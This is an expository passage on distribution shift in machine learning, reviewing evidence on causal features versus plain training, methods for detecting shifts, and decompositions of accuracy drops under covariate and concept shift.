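If mechanisms stay the same across domains, a model that uses only the causes of the label should transfer well. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used published research to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the label. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking count as causal. Obesity and diet are "arguably causal", because they affect diabetes but a diagnosis also changes how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

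They trained tree models, neural networks and specialised methods on each set of features and chose settings by source accuracy. The main experiment included about 42,000 models. On all 16 tasks, the best models using all features had the highest accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. Adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved target accuracy on all five tasks that had anticausal features. Used alone, however, anticausal features did no better in the source than always guessing the more common answer.

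Using only the causal features didn't reduce the loss of accuracy either. Models using all features lost significantly less accuracy on seven tasks. Models using causal features lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, where the model always predicted the more common outcome. IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

To check whether they might have misclassified a feature, Nastl and Hardt removed or added features one at a time. They also tried 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set, except on the task about students' answers. On that task, target accuracy improved when they left out the skill a question tests, even though that skill is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

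One weakness is that the strictly causal feature sets are tiny. To predict hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt kept 5 of 7,491 features. On seven tasks, models using the causal sets did little more than predict the more common label, so they may have done poorly because they lacked information rather than because their features were causal.

A table by Reddy and colleagues supports this reading. XGBoost averaged 69.9% target accuracy across TableShift datasets with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features, so almost all of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. Three of the other four methods they tested did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. The evidence against using only the causal features is therefore strong, but the case for adding every remaining feature is weaker than the headline result suggests.

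### The record in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no training objective significantly beat ERM at recognizing people's activities from phone sensor data, and that several did significantly worse. The best alternative, an enhanced version of plain training called ERM++, gained 0.8 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

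Results for language models are similar. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal activity of language models. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of training. Seven standard fixes, tried across two models, changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst fix removed the directions in the model's features that indicate which dataset a prompt came from. Those directions overlap with the ones that indicate malice, so removing them also discards useful information. The fixes were not tuned exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

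Some published gains also shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. Terra Incognita, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs of wild animals from cameras in different places. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published accuracy of 56.4% on it for IB-ERM, a variant of ERM that penalizes unnecessary information in the features, and 46.1% for ERM. In the paper's own runs, IB-ERM got 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, so the lead fell from 10.3 points to 1.3. On another dataset, Office-Home, IB-ERM did worse than ERM. The two ERM figures for Terra Incognita differ by 2.9 points, which is more than any DomainBed method's average advantage over ERM.

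The most repeatable gain in these studies comes from giving a model extra information. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) adds a short description of each domain, such as "a pencil sketch", to the inputs. On PACS, this beat pooled ERM for most of the pretrained networks tested, although the gain was marginal for the largest. The method needs a description of the new domain, which is easy to write for sketches but harder for a hospital when nobody has identified how it differs.

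### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

One explanation for ERM's record is that most benchmarks test the kind of shift it handles well. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds. In *diversity shift*, the target contains inputs from a region that the training data don't cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In *correlation shift*, a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses in the target. Sketches are a diversity shift for a model trained on photographs, and the reversed colours in the digits are a correlation shift.

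Methods rank differently on the two kinds of shift. When networks were chosen by their accuracy on the test domain, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on the coloured digits but lost by 5.6 points on DomainNet, a DomainBed dataset with no built-in spurious correlation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, of their seven datasets, only the coloured digits have domains that probably affect how images relate to labels. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about WILDS, whose satellite images don't reverse the correlations in the training data.

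Even under correlation shift, how much specialised methods help depends on the strength of the correlation and the amount of training data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data. Specialised methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. They still did much worse than a model trained without the spurious signal. When Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by 3 points with 500 training images and by 1 point with 2,000.

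In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose a way to recognize unsuitable benchmarks. On many benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. The digit and colour networks show the opposite, since the colour network does better in the source and far worse in the target. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they checked, so these datasets can't show whether a method avoids spurious features.

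Such failures also happen outside artificial datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes in the X-rays. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosing the condition, so the model could miss the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Averages can hide failures of this kind. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the target data of widely used benchmarks and found subsets, some containing more than half of the target examples, where models with higher source accuracy had *lower* target accuracy. They report that the examples in each subset share a recognizable meaning, which makes it less likely that the search found these subsets by chance.

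Accuracy on the line also depends on how developers train their models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the pattern can break down on satellite images when some training labels are wrong and the network fits them all. The pattern returned when training stopped early or the labels were clean.

These results are good evidence that the usual benchmarks understate the value of invariance, but they don't show that current invariance methods would beat plain training on better benchmarks. The coloured digits contain the kind of shift these methods are designed for, but no method scored above 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked networks without target labels.

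Nastl and Hardt suggest a related reason why plain training does well. They argue that if every domain is a reweighting of the others, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs. The shift is then covariate shift with overlap, and a well-specified model needs no correction. The argument can fail otherwise. For example, the pneumonia outbreak changed the proportions of sick and healthy patients, and the best prediction for someone with a cough changed from "healthy" to "pneumonia".

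### What pretraining explains

Large pretrained models may already have been trained on images from the "new" domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reports that a single linear layer trained by ERM on CLIP features averages 95.0% or 96.7% on PACS, depending on the version of CLIP. The DomainBed network reached 85.7%, so a better method now has much less room to improve accuracy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that CLIP's training data may include similar or identical images.

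Pretraining also brings domains closer together. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) measures how well a network's features connect the source and target domains, and lower values mean a better connection. On Terra Incognita, the value was 3.31 for a network trained by ERM and 0.63 for a pretrained model. The pretrained model also did better on PACS and on VLCS, another collection of photographs.

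To separate the effect of pretraining from that of the method, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) scores how well a pretrained model already matches each image to its class name. It then splits five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images and evaluates methods on each part. Most of the images with the very lowest scores were mislabeled, so the split needs care.

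Pretraining is a good explanation for high scores and small differences on image benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why ERM performs about as well as specialised methods, because it can help those methods just as much. It also can't explain the results on tabular data, where the tree models had no pretraining.

### Hidden variables and broken assumptions

Reddy and colleagues attribute how well ERM performs to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the label. A feature that doesn't cause the label can then improve predictions because it contains information about the hidden variables, which would explain why restricting a model to causal features lowers its accuracy.

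Their evidence from real data is weaker than the argument. They estimated covariate, label and concept shift in eight TableShift datasets and found all three in every one. But they report a concept shift of about 2 for seven of the datasets, and this measure can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. For food stamps they report 2.1, while their other estimates imply about 0.05. The same calculation still gives some concept shift in all eight datasets, so the shifts do seem to be mixed. Mixed shifts don't prove that a hidden variable is responsible, however, since a change in eligibility rules would also change P(Y|X).

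The mechanisms themselves may differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California, and that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to be universal. They also ran Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one. The other five results are consistent with violated assumptions, but the method also returns no causes when the domains are too similar to reject the empty set of predictors.

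Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The available domains usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict the label poorly in a particular target domain. Both reasons can hold even when the invariance assumption is true. In the lung example, the invariant rule had the lower error only if the questionnaire's noise more than tripled. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also performed better only under strong shifts.

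Accuracy alone can't show whether the invariance assumptions hold in these datasets. A model can lose accuracy in a new domain even if P(Y|causes) is the same there, because the new domain may contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. A more direct test would compare the outcomes of people with the same causal features in different domains, which requires labels from each domain and enough people whose features match.

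## Detecting a shift and telling which part changed

Before choosing a correction, a developer has to find out whether P and Q really differ. Two samples always differ a little by chance, so the developer needs a *two-sample test*, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

Suppose 11 of 100 August patients have a cough, and 26 of 100 January patients do. The *null hypothesis* is that both samples come from the same distribution. The *test statistic* measures how far apart the samples are. Here it is the difference in the number of coughing patients, which is 15. If the null hypothesis is true, a patient's month is unrelated to whether they cough. A *permutation test* shuffles the months among the 200 patients many times and recomputes the difference each time. About 1% of shuffles give a difference of 15 or more in either direction. This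 share is the *p-value*, and the test reports a shift if it is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

A 5% level means that if nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real shift. It depends on the size of the shift and of the samples, so a test that finds nothing may have had too little data. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) reports simulations with the population stability index, which credit analysts use to compare two histograms. When the mean moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, the index detected the shift 32% of the time with 200 records per sample and 96% of the time with 1,000.

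### Three detectors

*Per-feature tests* compare the two samples one input at a time. For each value z, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test computes the share of each sample at or below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Even if nothing has changed, testing 100 independent inputs at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm 99% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 inputs would need a p-value below 0.0005 to be flagged.

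Per-feature tests can't detect a change in how the inputs depend on each other. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) drew 50,000 points from each of two distributions that differed only in the correlation between two inputs, which was 0 in one and 0.2 in the other. KS tests on each input gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so neither detected the change. The change would matter if the label were the product of the two inputs, because the label's average would rise from 0 to 0.2.

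*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It uses a kernel, which scores the similarity of two cases from 1 (identical) down to almost 0 (far apart):

MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

Suppose a model has two inputs, each +1 or −1. In the source, all four combinations are equally common, while in the target the two inputs are always equal. Each input is still +1 half the time, so per-feature tests don't detect the shift. With the kernel exp(−distance²/4), the average similarity is 0.47 within the source, 0.57 within the target and 0.47 between them, so MMD² is 0.10 instead of the 0 it would be without a shift. A permutation test turns this into a p-value. The main drawback is that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size.

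The third detector is a *domain classifier*. The developer trains it on half of the data to tell source cases from target cases, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be no better than chance. With 200 held-out cases, half from each distribution, an accuracy above about 57% is evidence of a shift at the 5% level. The main drawback is that the classifier needs a fair amount of training data.

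### The Failing Loudly study

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these detectors on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Kernel tests lose power when the data has many features, so the paper also tested several ways to compress the images first. One method replaces the 784 pixels of a digit with the ten class probabilities from a classifier already trained to recognise the labels. A KS test then compares the distribution of each probability between source and target.

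They simulated ten shifts, including adding noise, rotating or zooming the images, removing images of one class, and making adversarial changes, which are small changes calculated to fool a classifier. They varied the share of images affected and the number of target images, and repeated everything on five random splits. The table shows how often four of the detectors found the shift at the 5% level.

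| Detector | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Lipton and colleagues proposed using classifier outputs to detect label shift. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, this method did best overall, even though most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts. It is also convenient, because a developer monitoring a classifier already has its outputs. The method would miss a shift that leaves the outputs unchanged, but Rabanser and colleagues think such a shift is very unlikely unless someone designs it that way.

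The strength of the shift affected detection more than the choice of detector did. A detector using class probabilities caught large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to catch small shifts at the same rate.

### How many samples each shift needs

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this experiment at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Their detection rates differed from the originals by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The table gives the smallest number of target images at which the median p-value fell below 5%, using either KS tests on pixels or MMD, whichever needed fewer images.

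| Shift | 10% affected | 50% affected | 100% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Rotation, movement or zoom | Not detected | 500 | 200 |
| Removing images of one class | Not detected | 10,000 | 500 |
| Adversarial changes | Not detected | No clear pattern | 500 |
| Image and class changes together | 50 | 50 or fewer | 50 or fewer |

The percentages don't mean the same thing in every row. Removing 10% of the zeros only lowers their share of the images from 10% to about 9%, so the tests unsurprisingly missed it. The combined shifts look easy to detect partly because, in the original design, they always include a large change. Whatever the percentage in the table, one version transforms half of the images and the other keeps only zeros.

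### Testing inputs and labels together

Detectors that use only unlabelled target data can show that P(X) changed but not why, since covariate shift and label shift can produce the same change in the inputs. They also can't detect a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

A developer with target labels can include the label as one more column when computing MMD. In the example with values of +1 and −1, suppose the second value is the label. P(X) and P(Y) are the same in source and target, but the label is unrelated to the input in the source and always equal to it in the target. MMD on the input and label together detects this concept shift.

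Pullu and colleagues compared shift tests on 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) doesn't. MMD on inputs and labels together detected the change in all five families. Simple tests of one column at a time, such as the population stability index, detected no change in four families, and did so in the fifth because of a flaw in the data generator. Pullu and colleagues point out that the joint tests may have reacted partly to a change in P(Y), so an alarm from them doesn't prove concept shift.

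They also tested the method on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system. They invented a label and changed the rule for assigning it partway through the data. To handle so many rows, they used an approximation of MMD whose computation grows only in proportion to the sample size. In one set of scenarios, the full change altered about 26% of the labels in a batch. The test flagged 80% of the affected batches and 3% of the others, though the 3% may be too low because some of those unaffected batches helped set the threshold. When the full change altered only about 1.4% of the labels, the test detected none of the affected batches.

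Per-feature KS tests raised an alarm on every batch, whether or not the rule had changed. Pullu and colleagues had sampled the reference data and the batches differently, so the values in two columns of identification numbers differed between them, and this triggered the alarms. They suggest removing such columns or sampling both datasets the same way.

### Which distribution changed

A joint test doesn't show which factor changed. DetectShift, which Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) present in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, uses labelled target data to test five distributions separately: the joint distribution, X, Y, X given Y, and Y given X. It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the source, which is zero only if the two agree. The total splits in two ways:

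KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

In the pneumonia outbreak, the total is 0.43. The first split gives 0.09 for X and 0.34 for Y given X, which looks like a concept shift plus a change in the inputs. The second split gives 0.43 for Y and 0 for X given Y, so the whole change is a label shift.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pool the labelled source and target cases, then split them into a training part and a test part.
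2. On the training part, fit classifiers that tell source from target using X and Y together, X alone, and Y alone. Their probabilities give estimates of the density ratios.
3. Average the logarithm of each ratio over the target cases in the test part. This estimates KL(X, Y), KL(X) and KL(Y), and subtraction gives the two conditional divergences.
4. To get a p-value, repeat step 3 many times on data altered to make the null hypothesis true, and count how often the result is at least as large as the original one.

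To test the distribution of X, of Y or of both jointly, step 4 shuffles the source and target tags. To test X given Y, it shuffles tags only among cases with the same label, which preserves the class frequencies of source and target. To test Y given X, it fits a model of the label given the inputs and replaces each target label with a random draw from that model.

Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method by creating label shift in two image collections and a set of product reviews. The tests detected changes in X, Y and Y given X but not in X given Y, as expected under label shift. In another experiment, the source was MNIST and the target mixed in a growing share of digits from USPS, another collection. The tests detected changes in X and X given Y but not in Y or Y given X, which suggests covariate shift. Importance weighting then improved a classifier's predictions, supporting that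 diagnosis. However, each test split had only about 310 images, so the test of Y given X could have missed a modest change.

Maia Polo and colleagues also applied DetectShift to monthly credit records from Brazil, where the label Y was whether a consumer would be late with a payment. The distribution of the inputs X drifted steadily from August 2019. From February 2020, changes in Y and in Y given X made up a larger share of the total shift. They suspect that this reflects the longer payment terms and lower interest rates that banks offered during the pandemic, but the tests can't confirm the cause.

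### Why Y given X is hard to test

Shuffling tags within a class works because many patients have the same label. But if an input is continuous, each patient's inputs may be unique, so a test of Y given X has to compare patients with similar inputs and assume that they have similar chances of being ill.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every pair of continuous distributions with the same P(Y|X), then its power is at most 5% against any change in P(Y|X), however large. Raising an alarm at random 5% of the time would work just as well.

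For example, suppose all the source patients in a sample are healthy and all the target patients are ill, although their blood pressures are similar. A concept shift could explain this, but so could a single unchanging rule in which illness depends on the sixth decimal place of the blood pressure, if the two groups differ in that decimal. A test that avoids false alarms under every rule of this kind can't detect a real concept shift either, because the samples look the same. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls such a look-alike the test's "blind spot".

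Shah and Peters had already proved a similar result in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), about testing whether two variables are independent given a third. Here the two variables are the label and the tag marking each example as source or target, and the third is the input.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) studies a weaker requirement, under which the false-alarm rate only has to settle at 5% or below for each distribution as the sample grows. Even then, every test has some alternatives that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, however much data it gets. But Sutherland also constructs a test that detects every alternative more than 5% of the time and, given enough data, almost always detects dependence above a chosen size.

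Practical tests therefore rely on assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews methods that assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the inputs has little effect on the label's distribution. Lee and colleagues propose weighting one sample by the density ratio of the inputs, then comparing the joint distributions with an ordinary two-sample test. If P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the weighted sample should match the other one. This requires an accurate density ratio, which is hard to get when the two samples' inputs overlap poorly. Errors in DetectShift's model of the label can raise its false-alarm rate above 5%. Small errors add up over the test cases, so a test with more cases needs a more accurate model.

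### Detection and harm

A detectable shift may be harmless. With a million records in each sample, a test will usually flag a change of 0.005 standard deviations in an average, although the change would affect hardly any predictions. Rabanser and colleagues even found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a test on them gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference appeared harmless. They also divided photographs of objects by camera angle, using angles from one half of the circle as the source and the other half as the target. Their tests detected the shift, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

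Tests on the inputs can also miss a harmful shift, as when the bank raised its cut-off for loans but the applicants' credit scores stayed the same.

Mougan and colleagues test for changes in Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to each prediction, to try to focus on changes that matter to the model. Inputs that the model doesn't use don't affect these values, and testing them revealed the change in correlation that the KS tests on the inputs had missed. Mougan and colleagues also give an example of detecting concept shift, but it compares the model with a second one trained on target labels. Without target labels, the Shapley values of a fixed model can't reveal a change in P(Y|X) if the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed.

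Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, and it separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments. But these are the most unusual target images, so the result may exaggerate the overall drop in accuracy. If only P(Y|X) has changed, the domain classifier has no basis for choosing which images to label. Labelling a random sample of target images avoids both problems.

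### Describing a shift in readable terms

A p-value doesn't show what has changed, and a list of differences in averages can be thousands of entries long. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift by a *transport map*, a rule that moves the source points so that they resemble the target. An optimal transport map may move every point differently, which makes it too complicated to interpret, so they restrict the map to simple forms. A *k-sparse* map changes at most k features. A *k-cluster* map divides the points into k groups and moves every point in a group by the same amount.

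To find a k-cluster map, they:

1. Pair source points with target points by optimal transport.
2. Cluster the pairs, so that each source group has a matching target group.
3. Move each source group by the difference between its average and that of its matching target group.

They score a map by the share of the squared Wasserstein distance between source and target that it removes. A map that turns the source into the target scores 100%, and one that moves nothing scores 0%. The user can add groups until the score stops improving much.

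In one example, the source is the men in a 1994 US census dataset and the target is the women. The features are age, years of education and whether a person earns more than $50,000. Overall, the share of high earners is about 20 percentage points lower among women. In a map with four groups, the largest gap is among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of the men are high earners, compared with 38% of the women.

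This doesn't mean that nearly all middle-aged men with a degree were high earners, because income helped define the groups, and this one consists mostly of men who already had high incomes. Kulinski and Inouye warn that users may mistake these maps for causal explanations and that the result can depend on how users scale the features. For example, measuring age in months instead of years would make age differences count for more in the pairing unless the user standardizes the features first.

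## How much of a performance drop each kind of shift explains

A test can show that P(Y|X) has changed, but not how much the change reduced accuracy. A developer choosing between reweighting old data and paying for new labels needs to know the size of that reduction. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky present distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which attributes part of a model's loss of accuracy to changes in the inputs and the rest to changes in Y given X.

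### Three parts of a drop

For a fixed model f, let R_P(x) be the expected loss on source cases with input x, and R_Q(x) the expected loss on target cases with the same input. The obvious split changes the inputs first and the labels second:

R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = (E_Q[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]) + E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]

The part in round brackets is the performance drop due to covariate shift, and the rest is the drop due to concept shift. Computing E_Q[R_P(X)] requires the source loss at every target input, but this loss is undefined for inputs outside the source distribution's support.

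DISDE compares the two losses only on inputs that source and target share. It defines a shared distribution S, with

S(x) proportional to P(x) Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is large where an input is common in both distributions and zero where it is missing from either. The drop is then the sum of three parts:

- *Harder familiar inputs*: E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]
- *Changed Y given X*: E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]
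- *Unfamiliar inputs*: E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]

Suppose a hospital's model moves to another hospital with older patients (the numbers are invented).

| Age | Share of source | Share of target | Share of S | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 40 to 69 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| 70 and over | 0% | 30% | 0% | Undefined | 35% |

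The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2 for patients under 40 and 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2 for those aged 40 to 69, so each group makes up half of S. The error is 9% on the source, 10% on source patients mixed as in S, 15% on target patients in the same mix, and 22% on the whole target. Of the 13-point rise, 1 point comes from harder familiar inputs, 5 from the change in Y given X, and 7 from unfamiliar inputs.

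The obvious way to split the performance drop would have required the source error for patients over 70. That error could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so covariate shift could have accounted for between −1.5 and 28.5 points of the drop.

Each part suggests a different remedy. If hard but familiar inputs have become more common, the developer can reweight the old data. If Y given X has changed, the developer needs labels from the target distribution or a new input variable. If the model fails on unfamiliar inputs, the developer should collect and label more such inputs.

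To estimate the parts, a developer needs labelled cases from both distributions:

1. Train a domain classifier, and let c(x) be its estimated probability that x came from the target.
2. Give each source case the weight c(x) and each target case the weight 1 − c(x). (This is for samples of equal size, and a small correction handles unequal ones.)
3. Take the weighted average loss of the source cases, which estimates E_S[R_P(X)], and that of the target cases, which estimates E_S[R_Q(X)].
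4. Subtract these from each other and from the ordinary average losses.

Patients over 70 appear only in the target, so the classifier gives them a target probability of 1 and they get a weight of zero. No weight exceeds 1 before rescaling, whereas the density ratio c(x) / (1 − c(x)) has no upper limit. However, if the classifier can tell whether nearly every case comes from the source or the target, few cases carry much weight and the estimates become noisy.

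### Employment and satellite images

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky first tried DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on 2018 census data to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, leaving education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in Y given X, 0.8 to familiar but harder inputs and 1.4 to unfamiliar ones, with standard errors of around a point or less. Most of the drop should fall under Y given X, because people in Maryland tend to be more educated and the inputs omitted education. A model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

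Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom were still in school, and tested on the general population. DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the accuracy drop to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to the other two parts. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

In a milder version, young people were only over-represented in the training data. Harder familiar inputs accounted for 2.0 points of the drop, changed Y given X for 0.3 and unfamiliar inputs for 5.2. Reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the largest part came from unfamiliar inputs, which supposedly call for new data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky warn that the division between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary. It is probably safer to add them together and check separately whether the source has enough cases of the kind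 the model gets wrong.

DISDE can also use a model's learned features instead of the raw inputs. The three researchers used this to study a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that predict the label but look the same in source and target. The task was to recognise land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. DANN did no better on the target than plain training (ERM).

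| Part of the accuracy drop, in points | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar features | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed label given features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Unfamiliar features | 4.6 | 1.5 |

DANN reduced the performance drop from shifted features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But the same features now had a different relationship to the labels in each period, which lowered performance by 5.3 points. Zhao and colleagues had shown in a one-dimensional example that aligning inputs can create a concept shift, and this seems to have happened here in a real network.

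### The WhyShift study

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census records and data on taxi rides and road accidents. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, including tree models, worst-case training, fairness methods and methods for imbalanced data. For each pair of source and target, they decomposed the accuracy drop of the best XGBoost model. The last column shows how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy across all the models, where 1 means perfect prediction.

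| Prediction | Source and target | Points lost | Share from changed Y given X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride takes 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Person has moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
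| Accident is severe | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is an artificial covariate shift, created by changing the mix of ages within one state. The comparison of 2010 with 2017 is the only natural shift in the table where changes in the inputs dominate. These two rows also have the highest R². When the distribution of Y given X changed a lot, a model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy much less well, and the ranking of methods varied from one target to the next.

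Liu and colleagues report that, among the 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points, a change in Y given X accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. Their introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%, and Namkoong repeats the 80% in a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*.

The number 169 also looks wrong. It equals the number of possible pairs in the six natural settings, one of which lost only 6.4 points. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, but both would fit a smaller group, such as 41 and 33 of 47 pairs. The conclusion that concept shift dominates these data holds either way, but it may rest on fewer pairs than the paper implies.

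The pairs are also not very varied, since 150 of the 169 compare a single source state with each of the others (or with Puerto Rico) on one of three census tasks. Counting only large losses may also favor concept shift, if the mild shifts are mostly covariate shifts. So the result is strong evidence about differences between places in American census data, but much weaker evidence about tabular data in general.

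*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the August 2025 revision of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), extends the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. It still finds that changes in Y given X are the most common kind of shift, and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. Model class and tuning mattered more than the set of distributions a worst-case method guards against. According to Namkoong, the worst cases these methods prepare for don't match the real targets.

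### Finding the missing variable

To find out why California's income model failed in Puerto Rico, Wang and colleagues looked for the kinds of people whose incomes followed a different pattern there:

1. Reweight the data from both places to the shared distribution.
2. Fit one income model to each place.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts how far the two models disagree about a person.

The tree picked out college graduates in management, business and educational jobs. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a variable for English proficiency from the census database. The accuracy drop between California and Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 points (81.7% to 71.4%) to 2.1 points (81.8% to 79.7%).

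The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so what works for one target may be useless for another.

The tree can also help decide whose labels to collect. For five types of model, adding 250 labelled people from the group it identified improved target accuracy more than adding 250 random people from Puerto Rico. Wang and colleagues call this result preliminary.

### Images and text

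Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what a person needs to choose the label. People in any country would label a photograph of a cat as a cat, but a census record omits much of what determines someone's income. Zeng and colleagues give a similar reason, that human labels are consistent across images.

This is plausible, but WhyShift contains no images or text, so it doesn't test the claim. The satellite study supports it for one dataset, since the change in labels given the features didn't lower the ERM network's performance. But that result depends on the features, as the DANN column shows. *Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the claim, because it treats omitted variables as a problem for language models too. For example, whether a comment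 counts as offensive can depend on who wrote it and where, which the text may not reveal. The paper derives bounds on how badly a model could do for a given strength of the omitted variables.

### Attributing a drop to single variables

Knowing that Y given X changed doesn't tell a developer which variable to investigate. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicted hospital readmission accurately for patients in general but not for those with heart failure. Retraining may help if certain diagnoses occur more or less often among those patients, but if doctors merely record the diagnoses differently, the hospital should fix the records.

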